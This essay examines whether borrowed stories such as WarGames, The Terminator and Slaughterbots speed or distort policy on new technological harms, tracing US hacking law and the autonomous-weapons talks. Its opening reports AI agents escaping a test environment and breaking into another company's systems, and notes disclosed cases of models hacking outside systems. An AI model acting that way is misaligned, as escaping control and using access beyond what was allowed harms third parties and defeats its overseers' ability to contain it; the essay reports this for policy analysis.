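# Fiction as precedent: do borrowed stories speed or distort policy on new AI harms?

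## How a story can shape a rule, and how to tell whether it did

New technologies often cause harm before the law has a term for it, and the officials, campaigners and journalists who have to respond tend to turn to a story they already know. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorization. Later that month, the Associated Press article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) opened with "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us" and compared the incident to Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, in which a military computer network named Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity.

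On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee discussed the incident at a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, argued from product law that AI agents are "a product" and that people who make a product recklessly should answer for the damage (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). His planned bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

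So the remedy came from the law of defective products, although the headline came from a film. The film may still have influenced the response, for example by making senators take the hacking seriously sooner. That is hard to establish, as it is whenever people credit a story with a rule.

### What a fictional precedent is

A fictional precedent is a story that people already know when a harm appears and then use as the reference case for it. It resembles an ordinary analogy, except that a writer invented the outcome, as a screenwriter did for the war with Skynet. Hawley's comparison with products rests instead on real injuries and on court decisions about who pays, and anyone can look up how those decisions worked out.

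A forecast is different again, because a forecaster attaches a probability and usually a date to a claim, and so can turn out to be wrong. Scenarios are closest to fiction. Their writers also invent events, but they do it to think through a decision, and a careful team writes several. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes a Worldbuilding Competition that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large risks, held for teams from mixed disciplines. One team imagined a central AI that shares out goods fairly, and another imagined digital nations without territory. Readers can compare these futures, which they can't do with a single famous film.

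The categories overlap. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of methods for thinking ahead about AI, includes novels and films, and many novelists mean their books as warnings. Whatever its author intended, a story becomes a precedent through how people use it after the harm has arrived.

### Four possible effects

A story could help officials accept sooner that a harm is real and needs a response. Rosborough points out in *Science Fiction and AI* that when something is truly novel, nobody can yet measure it well, and policy-makers who lack the usual facts fall back on speculation and imagined futures. One sentence about a film that half the committee has seen gives lawmakers a common picture of the harm.

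The same picture can be wrong. Mis-specification means describing a problem in a way that leaves out the harm that is occurring or treats it as secondary. It works through the frame, the way of presenting an issue that says what the problem is, who is to blame and what remedy fits. If Skynet is the frame for the Hugging Face break-in, the problem is a hostile machine, the machine is to blame, and the remedy is to fight it or switch it off. The lawsuit over the break-in used a different frame, one that did not involve hostility. Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law and asked for an injunction to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American that actual AI systems "have no malevolence", and a rule that applied only to malevolent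 systems would miss an agent that does damage while pursuing an ordinary task.

Anchoring is the pull of a first example on later judgements. It shows in a rule when the drafter has written the text around an imagined failure although observed ones were available. Anchoring can do damage even when everyone involved knows a film is fiction, because the drafter still starts from its plot and adjusts.

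A story can also make it harder to adopt any rule. Science-fictionalization means treating a real issue as unserious because it sounds like science fiction. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, offers limited evidence of this. Almost all the experts thought that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, belonged more to fiction than to reality, though they may have had good technical reasons at the time. One said that the words "artificial intelligence" bring the Terminator to mind. Campaigners had encountered the same association for years. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," Javorsky said of the institute's early work on AI risk.

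One story can have several of these effects at once. For example, a film may cause a hearing to happen a year earlier and also lead the participants to focus on the wrong questions.

### What the experiments support

The psychology behind the second and third of these worries goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). In its best-known demonstration, subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in groups that saw the wheel give 10, and 45 in groups that saw 65. A 55-point difference between arbitrary numbers therefore led to a 20-point difference between estimates. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

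People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the sequence written from 8 to 1 and 512 among those who saw it from 1 to 8, presumably because each group multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. The right answer is 40,320. This is perhaps the closer parallel to legislation, in which a drafter works out a first case and extends it to the rest.

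Still, this is only a parallel. The experiments concern numbers and snap judgements, while a bill goes through months of argument, including from lobbyists and government lawyers who try to change the text. The experiments make it plausible that a story could anchor a rule, but they cannot show that any particular story did.

Tversky and Kahneman also describe availability, the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked subjects how many committees could be formed from ten people. The median guess was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, since every choice of two members leaves a group of eight, but small committees are easier to picture. They argued that, in the same way, a vivid account of everything that might go wrong can make an expedition seem exceedingly risky, whatever the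 real odds, and that people may badly underestimate a danger that is hard to imagine.

The psychologist John Carroll tested imagination more directly in a 1978 paper, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and those who had imagined a candidate's victory then rated it as more likely. Film-makers do this kind of imagining for an audience, at length. Survey experiments have tested the separate question of whether an hour of television changes support for AI rules.

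### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, often heard "like the Terminator movies" when advanced AI came up. His *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) explains why reasoning from a film is an error even when nobody believes the film is true.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument is that storytellers need suspense and forecasters don't. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who noted that films almost never show humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning, although that may be likelier than a war that human heroes win. A novelist also has to decide what happens in each scene and can't write "I don't know", so by the end a reader has absorbed dozens of specific assumptions under a single short title.

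It also matters why people are discussing a particular story at all. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep people in capsules, is one of 2<sup>100</sup> possible futures. Picking it out takes 100 bits. The first 98 narrow the field to four candidates, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to reach a shortlist. Someone who starts by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has put one candidate on the shortlist without gathering any of that evidence.

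The opening question also shapes what people discuss. *The Matrix* brings to mind armies, two sides and a winner, rather than how many different kinds of mind an AI might have or how far the outcome depends on the way people build it. Yudkowsky observes that people treat *The Terminator* as a historical case from somewhere else rather than as prophecy. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack, but people object that building a very smart AI "led to" nuclear war in the film. Yudkowsky admits to the same mistake. When someone cited a weak character from a Vernor Vinge novel in an argument over whether brain implants would make people smarter, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

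Yudkowsky's evidence is conversation and introspection, and the essay concerns technology that did not yet exist. Fictional precedents, by contrast, come up after something has gone wrong. Nobody needed a film to put "an AI agent breaks into another company" on the shortlist in August 2026, because it had happened. The argument from bits is therefore much weaker after an incident, but the argument about agendas still fully applies, because people can know the facts and still spend the hearing on questions taken from a film.

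### The case for fiction

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

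A story may ease the bind a little, since a writer can describe effects before anyone has measured them. Javorsky argues that "you can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine." Yadav (2024) goes further in *Science Fiction as the Blueprint* and proposes science fiction as a regular tool of anticipatory policy. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that a short story by Paolo Bacigalupi had shown him a connection in robotics law that he had never considered. That is one expert's account of one story, but it is the kind of effect a story would need to have to shape a rule.

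Stories may be a better source of knowledge about people than about machines. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) classified 115 fictional AI systems. They warn that technical inaccuracy may make such works a poor reference for serious discussion, but think the works could help researchers understand how people might react to new systems.

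Hudson, Finn and Wylie, in a 2023 article in the journal *AI & Society*, looked for policy lessons in almost 100 recent works of science fiction about AI, and also interviewed technologists and writers. They found that AI remains deeply ambiguous. In the fiction, it was often unclear how much agency a system had, where the system began and ended, or who owned and controlled it. A story can therefore convey that something will go wrong without making clear whom to regulate. This matters to legislators because a bill may have to settle these questions. Hawley's planned bill, for example, depends on how responsibility is divided between the firm that designs an agent and the user who deploys it.

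An early story is also a gamble in Collingridge's terms. If it depicts the wrong harm, officials may spend the years when a technology is easiest to control on the wrong fix, and that fix may last. Rosborough uses copyright as a warning. One tradition justifies copyright with a story about overgrazed common land and treats it as an incentive to produce works for the public. Another, which descends from Kant and Hegel, treats a work as an extension of its author's personality. Centuries later, the two traditions still support different answers in disputes over the scope of protection. Rosborough advises AI lawmakers to get the story right and to consider more than one.

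### Four questions

Influence and resemblance look alike from a distance. Four questions help to separate them.

1. **Did officials or drafters invoke the story on the record?** The places to look are speeches, hearing transcripts, committee reports and the preamble of the rule. A journalist's comparison does not count. An official's does, though weakly, since politicians also cite films to sell bills that their staff have already written. Silence settles little, because people forget or conceal what moved them. Asking them helps, and Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, studied campaigners against "killer robots" for this reason.
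2. **What bills, experts or incidents were already there?** If a bill was in draft before the film came out, the film can at most have hurried it along.
3. **Does the imagined failure match the observed one?** A close match makes early warning possible. A poor match, together with a rule that fits the film, points to mis-specification.
4. **Which words of the rule follow the story?** The best evidence of all is wording that would be puzzling to someone who had never heard of the story.

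The evidence on the Hugging Face case is thin so far. The comparison with Skynet came from the press. Roll Call reports that AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked outside systems. Those incidents were reason enough for a hearing. The match with the film is partial, since an AI did get out of its makers' control but did not start a war. "Reckless design" is a term from injury lawsuits. The film may have drawn attention to the hearing, but none of this is evidence that it shaped the bill.

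No set of questions removes the selection problem, which is that people remember the stories that seemed to come true. Admirers of *Star Trek* often mention that its communicators look like mobile phones, but seldom that the series failed to foresee spam. Tversky and Kahneman found the same habit when they read out lists of famous men and women. Subjects wrongly judged that the sex whose names were more famous was also the more numerous. Well-known successes make fiction look like a better guide than it is. To measure its record, one would need to count every story that imagined a technological harm, including the forgotten ones, and see how many of those harms occurred.

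Legislatures also respond to many harms for which no well-known film exists, and discussions of fiction and policy leave those cases out. Anyone who collects only the cases in which somebody cited a story can learn how the story worked in each one, but not how often stories matter.

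## WarGames and the first US hacking law

*WarGames* is the best-documented case of a film that people credit with a law. It opened in the United States on 3 June 1983. David Lightman, a Seattle teenager, changes a grade using a password he found at school, then has his home computer dial phone numbers one after another to find other computers. One of them belongs to the military and simulates nuclear war. David thinks it is a game and starts playing, and the computer tries to finish the game with real missiles.

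### From Camp David to the statute book

President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David that weekend, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). On 8 June, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, Reagan asked whether anyone else had seen it. Nobody had, so he recounted the plot. In MEL Magazine's account, the defense experts in the room suppressed smirks as he spoke. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

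All the retellings of this exchange go back to one book, Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory: The Secret History of Cyber War*, so having many of them doesn't strengthen the evidence. The evidence for what followed is stronger. In September 1984, fifteen months after the question, the White House issued National Security Decision Directive 145, which Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) describes as the first White House policy directive on hacking. It called for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's telecommunications and automated information systems, a much wider subject than the teenage hacking in *WarGames*.

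Congress also had real break-ins to respond to. In the summer of 1983, the press reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee calling themselves the 414s had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, the Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital and elsewhere. They do not seem to have been looking for secrets. BRG's *Nervous System* describes one intruder, using the name "DEMO", who mainly wanted to know which games the laboratory's computers had and became impatient when told there were none.

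On 26 September a House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman opened three days of hearings on computer security by showing the scene from *WarGames* in which David changes the grade. Glickman said he had been told it was "quite realistic" about what real hackers do, according to Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law*. The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. When a congressman asked him when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, he answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." The subcommittee's report, House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), records that the group had created a new account at Los Alamos so they could get back in. They named it "Joshua", after the password in the film.

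The account name is better evidence of the film's influence than most of what survives from Washington, but it shows influence on the hackers rather than on lawmakers.

In October 1984 Congress passed the Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as part of a larger crime package. The act made it a felony to obtain classified information by accessing a computer without authorization. Unauthorized access to a financial institution's computerized records or to a federal government computer was a misdemeanor. On 16 October 1986 Reagan signed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which rewrote and widened these offenses and remains the main federal law against hacking.

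### What the film started and what it hurried

Congress had been considering computer crime for years before *WarGames* came out. In 1976 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, identified 69 computer-related crimes in federal programs, with losses of more than $2 million. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a computer crime bill in 1977, but it failed in two successive Congresses, partly because members thought it stretched federal jurisdiction too far. This history comes from *Computer Crime* (1986), a chapter in a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that then advised Congress on technical matters. Florida passed its own law in 1978, and Bill Nelson, one of the legislators behind it, introduced a version of Ribicoff's bill in Congress in 1981.

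Nelson's bill had a hearing in September 1982, nine months before the film came out. The transcript, *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (House Committee on the Judiciary, 1984), shows that officials already understood the gap in the law. Roger Olsen of the Justice Department described a man named Seidlitz, who had stolen software by dialing into a former employer's computer. Federal prosecutors could act only because 2 of his 50 calls had crossed a state line. Even so, Olsen said that without statistics he could not "in all candor" tell Congress that a law was clearly needed.

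Something close to the film's opening had already happened. In 1980 the FBI's New York office identified a group of middle-school children who had used a school computer to get into more than 20 others in the United States and Canada. The children destroyed inventory and billing figures at a Canadian firm, which had to work hard to replace them. The case appears in draft FBI testimony from October 1983, kept in *Computer Crime*, a folder of White House legal files at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. The case did not lead to a national debate or a federal law.

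Lawmaking on computer crime sped up after the summer of 1983. The 98th Congress (1983–84) considered at least ten measures on the subject. *Attacks on computers*, a summary prepared at Los Alamos, counts six in the House in 1983 alone. According to the FBI's draft testimony, 21 states had computer crime laws in October 1983. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 45 by late 1985, though three had made only minor changes to existing codes.

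*WarGames* was one of several things pushing the country toward a hacking law, along with the 414s and the spread of computers. The country had an estimated 5,000 desktop computers in 1978 and nearly 5 million in 1986, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee report reproduced in Justia's *Oracle Corporation et al v. SAP AG et al* (2010). The Office of Technology Assessment thought that publicity about hackers provided some of the motivation to finally act. It mentioned the film only in a footnote, beside two issues of *Newsweek*, as an example of that publicity.

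Others give the film a bigger role. Alper (2014), in *Can Our Kids Hack It With Computers?*, cites a 2008 study by the media scholar Stephanie Ricker Schulte, who argued that *WarGames* largely provided the impetus and the framework for the hearings behind the 1984 act. Alper's own material, 74 issues of computing magazines for families and children, supports the claim about impetus. One 1984 article granted that the film was "just a movie" but said it had brought the realities of computer raiding to America's attention.

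The weakest version of the story, that Reagan asked for the law, conflicts with White House files. The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* reports that his administration demanded legislation on the risks the film had raised. But in November 1983, five months after the question to Vessey, the Justice Department drafted testimony urging the House to drop the computer provisions from a pending bill on credit card fraud. The department had not decided whether it wanted a computer crime law, and thought that considering one "may be premature". The administration sent Congress its own bill in 1984, when House members had already been working on theirs for a year.

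If Kaplan's account is right, *WarGames* probably did start the White House review that ended in NSDD-145. At most, the film hurried the statute, and no record lets us separate its effect from that of the 414s. Its closest link to the statute's text is the House committee's report on the 1984 bill, No. 98-894. According to later accounts, that report includes a statement by Telenet, a data-network company, that the film realistically represented how a personal computer could dial and enter other systems. The film did get that technique right, but the statement would not explain why Congress chose one kind of offense over another.

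### The threat from inside

Glickman's subcommittee had watched the clip and questioned a real hacker, but in April 1984 it concluded that the greatest threat to computer systems came from people with permission to use them, despite the media's focus on hackers and other outsiders. Willis Ware, a computer security expert at the RAND Corporation, had testified that in the commercial world the technical threat from outside was "at present minimal". In most known cases the culprit was an authorized user who knew the system well enough to exploit it. A Treasury official listed five kinds of people who threatened the department's systems. "Recreational" intruders came fourth, after thieves of public money and people seeking financial or national security secrets.

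The witnesses described harms that had actually occurred. Donn Parker of the research institute SRI International listed the largest known cases involving computers, including a $21.3 million bank embezzlement, a $67 million inventory fraud, and an airliner crash that killed 257 people, which he attributed to negligent programming of a navigation computer.

Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote more bluntly that there was "no question" that the significance of teenage hackers had been "overblown". Many of the incidents had done little damage, and simple safeguards would have stopped others. Experts agreed almost unanimously that outside break-ins mattered far less than abuse by insiders. The OTA cited interviews by a federal inspector general's office with 46 people who had defrauded the government by computer. They were typically young, well-regarded employees,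 such as caseworkers and clerks, who entered false data to make the system issue money. Most had accomplices, the frauds lasted six months on average, and personal debt was a common motive.

These numbers have problems too. The analysts did not know whether the 46 were typical, and they warned that every survey they cited had serious flaws. Parker told Congress that most of the 1,100 cases in his files had come to light by accident, and wondered how many clever offenders nobody caught. Skilled outsiders could therefore be missing from the figures. Still, officials had to act on the evidence they had, and nearly all of it implicated employees.

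This is mis-specification in the press and in public debate. The subcommittee avoided it, and recommended stricter clearance for federal workers who handled sensitive data, training on computer abuse, and a national commission to study the whole subject. But writing the criminal law was the job of another committee, Judiciary, and of William Hughes, who chaired its subcommittee on crime.

### Trespass or fraud

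Hughes could choose between two models. Under the first, which the Office of Technology Assessment called the "tool" approach, the crime is fraud, theft or damage, and the computer is the means, as the mail is in mail fraud. Under the second, trespass, the crime is getting in without authorization, whatever the intruder does next.

The choice matters most for insiders. If a clerk at an insurance company enters false claims on a system she uses every day, the tool approach requires a prosecutor to prove the fraud. The trespass approach also requires proof that her access was unauthorized. That isn't a problem with a boy who dials in from his bedroom, but it is hard with the clerk, because the company gave her a password and expected her to use it.

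Most of the rival bills took the tool approach. Olsen explained in 1982 that Ribicoff's bill had deliberately borrowed the language of mail and wire fraud so that courts could rely on existing decisions. It had also added a clause on illegal access. A bill before Hughes's subcommittee in November 1983, with nearly the same title as the eventual act, would have punished anyone who "uses a computer with intent to execute a scheme to defraud". By July 1984, Hughes had made unauthorized access the core of the offense in a House version.

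The encyclopedia entry *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984* quotes the House report on the bill, which refers specifically to hackers able to "trespass into both private and public computer systems". In the FBI's draft testimony of October 1983, Floyd Clarke, a senior official in its criminal division, asked Congress to clarify the law of trespass for computers. Young intruders kept saying that they had meant no harm and had found no security in their way. Clarke answered that a person who walks into an unlocked house and rummages through the closets may still be trespassing. The comparison to trespass did not need a film. The plot of *WarGames* would lead a viewer to a different conclusion, because David means well and the people at fault are the ones who left a missile computer connected to a telephone line.

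The wording test, one of the four for influence, gives only weak evidence that *WarGames* shaped the law, because someone who had never seen the film would still understand "without authorization."

The 1984 act also covered people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a purpose outside that permission. Civil liberties groups and several senators objected that an agency could use this against an employee who passed public information to a reporter. The 1986 act replaced the language about purpose with the phrase "exceeds authorized access". For the offense of breaking into government computers, the Senate committee limited insiders' liability further. Its report, which Justia reproduces, described "a simple trespass offense" for outsiders, while employees who strayed into files within their own department would face discipline at work instead of prosecution. The committee wanted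 to spare clerks who looked at files they shouldn't have, and it explained the choice at length without crediting any film. To show the danger from outsiders, it cited the 414s, who had reached the radiation treatment records of 6,000 cancer patients and could have altered the doses. The 1986 act also added a fraud offense, which required unauthorized or excessive access.

Courts disagreed for decades about whether an employee with a valid password and a bad motive "exceeds authorized access." In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had looked up people he knew in the agency's database. In 2015 another overturned a police officer's conviction for doing much the same with a police database.

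The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to search a license-plate database in what turned out to be an FBI sting, and received an 18-month sentence. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The justices ruled six to three that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering files or databases that are off limits to them. Their reason for opening permitted ones is irrelevant. Chief Justice John Roberts was among the dissenters. As a young White House lawyer in 1983, he had reviewed the administration's draft testimony on computer crime and found no objections.

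After *Van Buren*, an official who takes a bribe to look up files he is allowed to open does not violate the main federal hacking law, although other statutes, such as those on bribery, may still apply to him. In 1984, the subcommittee had ranked people like him as the greatest threat. I don't blame the film for this, since the 1986 committee had civil-liberties reasons for going easy on employees, and the Court's majority worried about making criminals of ordinary computer users.

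The act's reach over outsiders has grown a great deal in the same period. One of its main offenses originally covered only financial records, but in 1996 Congress extended it to information of any kind, as long as the conduct involved an interstate or foreign communication, according to *CFAA Background*, a page by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Fifteen years later, federal prosecutors used the act against Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded 4.8 million academic articles through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. Eleven of the 13 charges against him fell under the act. The archive's owner declined to pursue the matter, but the prosecution continued until Swartz's suicide at 26. Alper finds it cruelly ironic that prosecutors mischaracterized Swartz under a law that rested on a mischaracterization of young hackers.

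### Outsiders after 1986

The film's admirers can fairly reply that the threat from hackers could grow, and some of their support comes from the officials who played hackers down. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that external threats might grow as telecommunications linked more computers, and noted reports that organized crime was taking up hacking. Ware said that once companies had their own staff and the simple attacks under control, sophisticated technical threats would become more important.

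In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. He became the first person convicted of a felony under the 1986 act. An offense requiring intent to defraud would have fitted his case badly, because he had not tried to take anything. Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* calls Congress "prescient" for acting when, by one measure, only 8 percent of American households had a computer. When a legal group sued OpenAI in 2026 over its agents' entry into Hugging Face, it relied on a California computer-access law that provides a remedy whether or not anyone meant to steal.

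In Collingridge's terms, the early law was a gamble that partly succeeded. *WarGames* was right that intruders got in through telephone lines and weak passwords, but it misrepresented the typical intruder of 1983. Patrick told the subcommittee that "common sense ideas and attitudes" could prevent most of the break-ins. Los Alamos, for one, had never changed a password printed in the manufacturer's manual. A criminal statute could punish anyone who used that password, but the password would still need to be changed.

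### The machine in the film

The danger in *WarGames* comes from automated launch as well as David's break-in. Early in the film, a drill shows that some missile officers will not turn their launch keys when ordered to, so the military hands the launch to a computer that cannot tell a game from a war. Kaplan reports that Reagan followed up by asking Vessey whether someone could "break into our most sensitive computers". Both his question and the legislation concerned the intruder rather than the automated launch.

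There was reason to worry about the machine too. Less than a day before Glickman's subcommittee watched its clip from WarGames, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The incident did not become public until the 1990s, so no one in the hearing room could have cited it.

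American launches have always required people to act on a president's order, which may be why an explicit rule about AI seemed unnecessary for so long. One came in October 2022, when the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, 41 years after the film and 38 years after the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no way to check whether either side complied.

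## The Terminator and the talks on killer robots

The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons. Since 2013, governments have also argued in Geneva over how much of the decision to attack with conventional weapons they may hand to a machine. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. The talks concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Newspapers call these weapons killer robots, and the killer robot most people know is the one in *The Terminator*, which has a metal skeleton under human skin.

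The evidence on killer robots is better than the evidence on *WarGames*, which comes from retellings of a White House meeting. The political scientist Charli Carpenter watched the campaign against killer robots as it formed. She interviewed leading campaigners and spent two years observing their events for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*. Scholars had often asserted that popular culture affects world politics, she wrote, but had rarely tested this with observational data.

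### "Science fiction" as a reason to stay away

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, began warning the public about armed robots in 2007, and in 2009 he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They needed the support of the large humanitarian organizations, which had helped to win treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Carpenter found that from 2007 to 2010 the label "science fiction" kept those organizations away. Carpenter calls this a disabling effect, because the association with films made it harder for a serious group to take up the subject. It is the clearest documented case of science-fictionalization.

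The organizations had other reasons to hesitate. They build campaigns on injuries, and there were no survivors of autonomous weapons to interview. Many of the same people were also busy with cluster munitions until 2008. The effect of the label is hard to separate from that of the lack of victims, since calling something science fiction partly means that it hasn't happened yet. But Carpenter's subjects mentioned the label themselves, which is stronger evidence that it mattered than an outsider's guess.

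Supporters of military AI also had to contend with the label "science fiction." In *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (2023), Ian Reynolds, who studied how American defense officials talk about films, quotes Lieutenant General John Shanahan of the Air Force, who told Congress that people needed to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction." Shanahan wanted the armed forces to adopt the technology that Sharkey wanted governments to restrain, but both had to persuade listeners that it existed.

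### A name that got attention

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The following April a coalition of organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The name was deliberately provocative and won attention that the diplomats' term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", would not have. Carpenter counts this as an enabling effect. Audiences already had a picture of a killer robot, so campaigners could move straight to the argument about law.

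Carpenter also found that campaigners kept film imagery out of their documents. They wanted the name to attract reporters, but did not want diplomats asking about science fiction. They did not avoid such imagery everywhere. Carpenter's bibliography lists two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's own site, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", for Human Rights Watch. Wareham published the second on 7 May, the week before governments held their first expert meeting on the subject. On the day the meeting opened, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a post headed "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". So the campaign used fiction to publicize the talks but left it out of the legal case it put to governments.

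The third effect Carpenter describes is lubricating. Engineers, lawyers, diplomats and reporters had little shared vocabulary, but they had seen the same films, and a reference or a joke made it easier for them to talk. This effect is probably real but almost impossible to measure, since it would not appear in any treaty draft.

Carpenter's most important finding is that fiction did not cause the campaigners' concern. They worried about whether a machine could tell a civilian from a soldier, and about who would be responsible if it could not. Campaigners had a motive to deny fiction's influence, because critics were accusing them of having watched too many films, but the dates support them. *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and became very famous, yet no campaign against killer robots followed for 28 years. Armed drones and advances in robotics came shortly before the campaign did. Kevin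 Young and Carpenter later used a survey to examine whether such films sway the general public, a separate question that Michael Horowitz approached through an experiment.

If the label delayed discussion of the subject by a few years before 2012, the name "killer robots" may have helped make up some of that time. In November 2013, a year after the Human Rights Watch report, the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Headlines still used the name when talks faltered in November 2026, including Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

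### The same film, three remedies

American officials used *The Terminator* to raise their own questions. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", asking what happens when a machine can kill, has artificial intelligence, and nobody knows what is in its mind. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines turn out to decide faster, even if badly.

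Reynolds, who quotes both men, thinks this language is risky because it can make a faster arms program look like the way to safety, since no country wants to be without weapons its rivals have. Campaigners who mention the film want a ban, while Work's use of it leads to competition. The film made the problem vivid but left the remedy open, so people used it to argue for the one they already favored.

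A third official used the film for reassurance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Crowder (2017) about meeting a very senior Defense Department official, who said "with a straight face" that experts had been consulted and there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell had come to talk about a different danger, that a few people could launch a very large number of weapons. The official had answered a worry from the film and could leave the meeting thinking the subject was closed.

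That is mis-specification by an official with real power over the weapons, although the only account of it is Russell's. The episode persuaded him to make a film.

### *Slaughterbots*

*Slaughterbots* is less than eight minutes long. The chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, presents a palm-sized drone with face recognition and a small explosive charge. The drone flies at a mannequin and blows open its skull. A $25 million order, the audience learns, would be enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then obtain the drones and use them to kill senators from one party, followed by student activists whose views they have found online. Russell appears at the end to say that the film shows the results of combining technologies that already exist.

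Russell wrote a one-page outline, a production company wrote most of the script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film. The institute released it in November 2017, and campaigners showed it that month at the Geneva talks. The film had more than two million views within weeks.

This story is an unusual fictional precedent because its makers designed it to replace another one. Every drone in it does what its owner wants, and the horror comes from the number of drones. Russell explained the point to Crowder with a line of computer code, a loop that repeats an instruction a billion times. Just as Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees, he argued, an army that gives software the decision to kill "can have as much death as you want." Breaking Defense (2019) concluded from Russell's argument that people should fear the wrong humans getting hold of the machines,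 not robots that rebel.

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the film "works great" as propaganda and fails as an argument. "It's very much science fiction," Scharre wrote in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, in an article whose opening also appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). So the film that Russell made to get away from Skynet earned the same label. Scharre gave reasons, however, which the Skynet official had not needed to do. Mind Matters (2018) lists the four things that Scharre said the film takes for granted:

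- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defense against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these assumptions "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Armies were already working on ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. A treaty would not prevent terrorists from building crude weapons at home. Scharre also doubted that a ban would cover the film's drones, because they target individuals so precisely.

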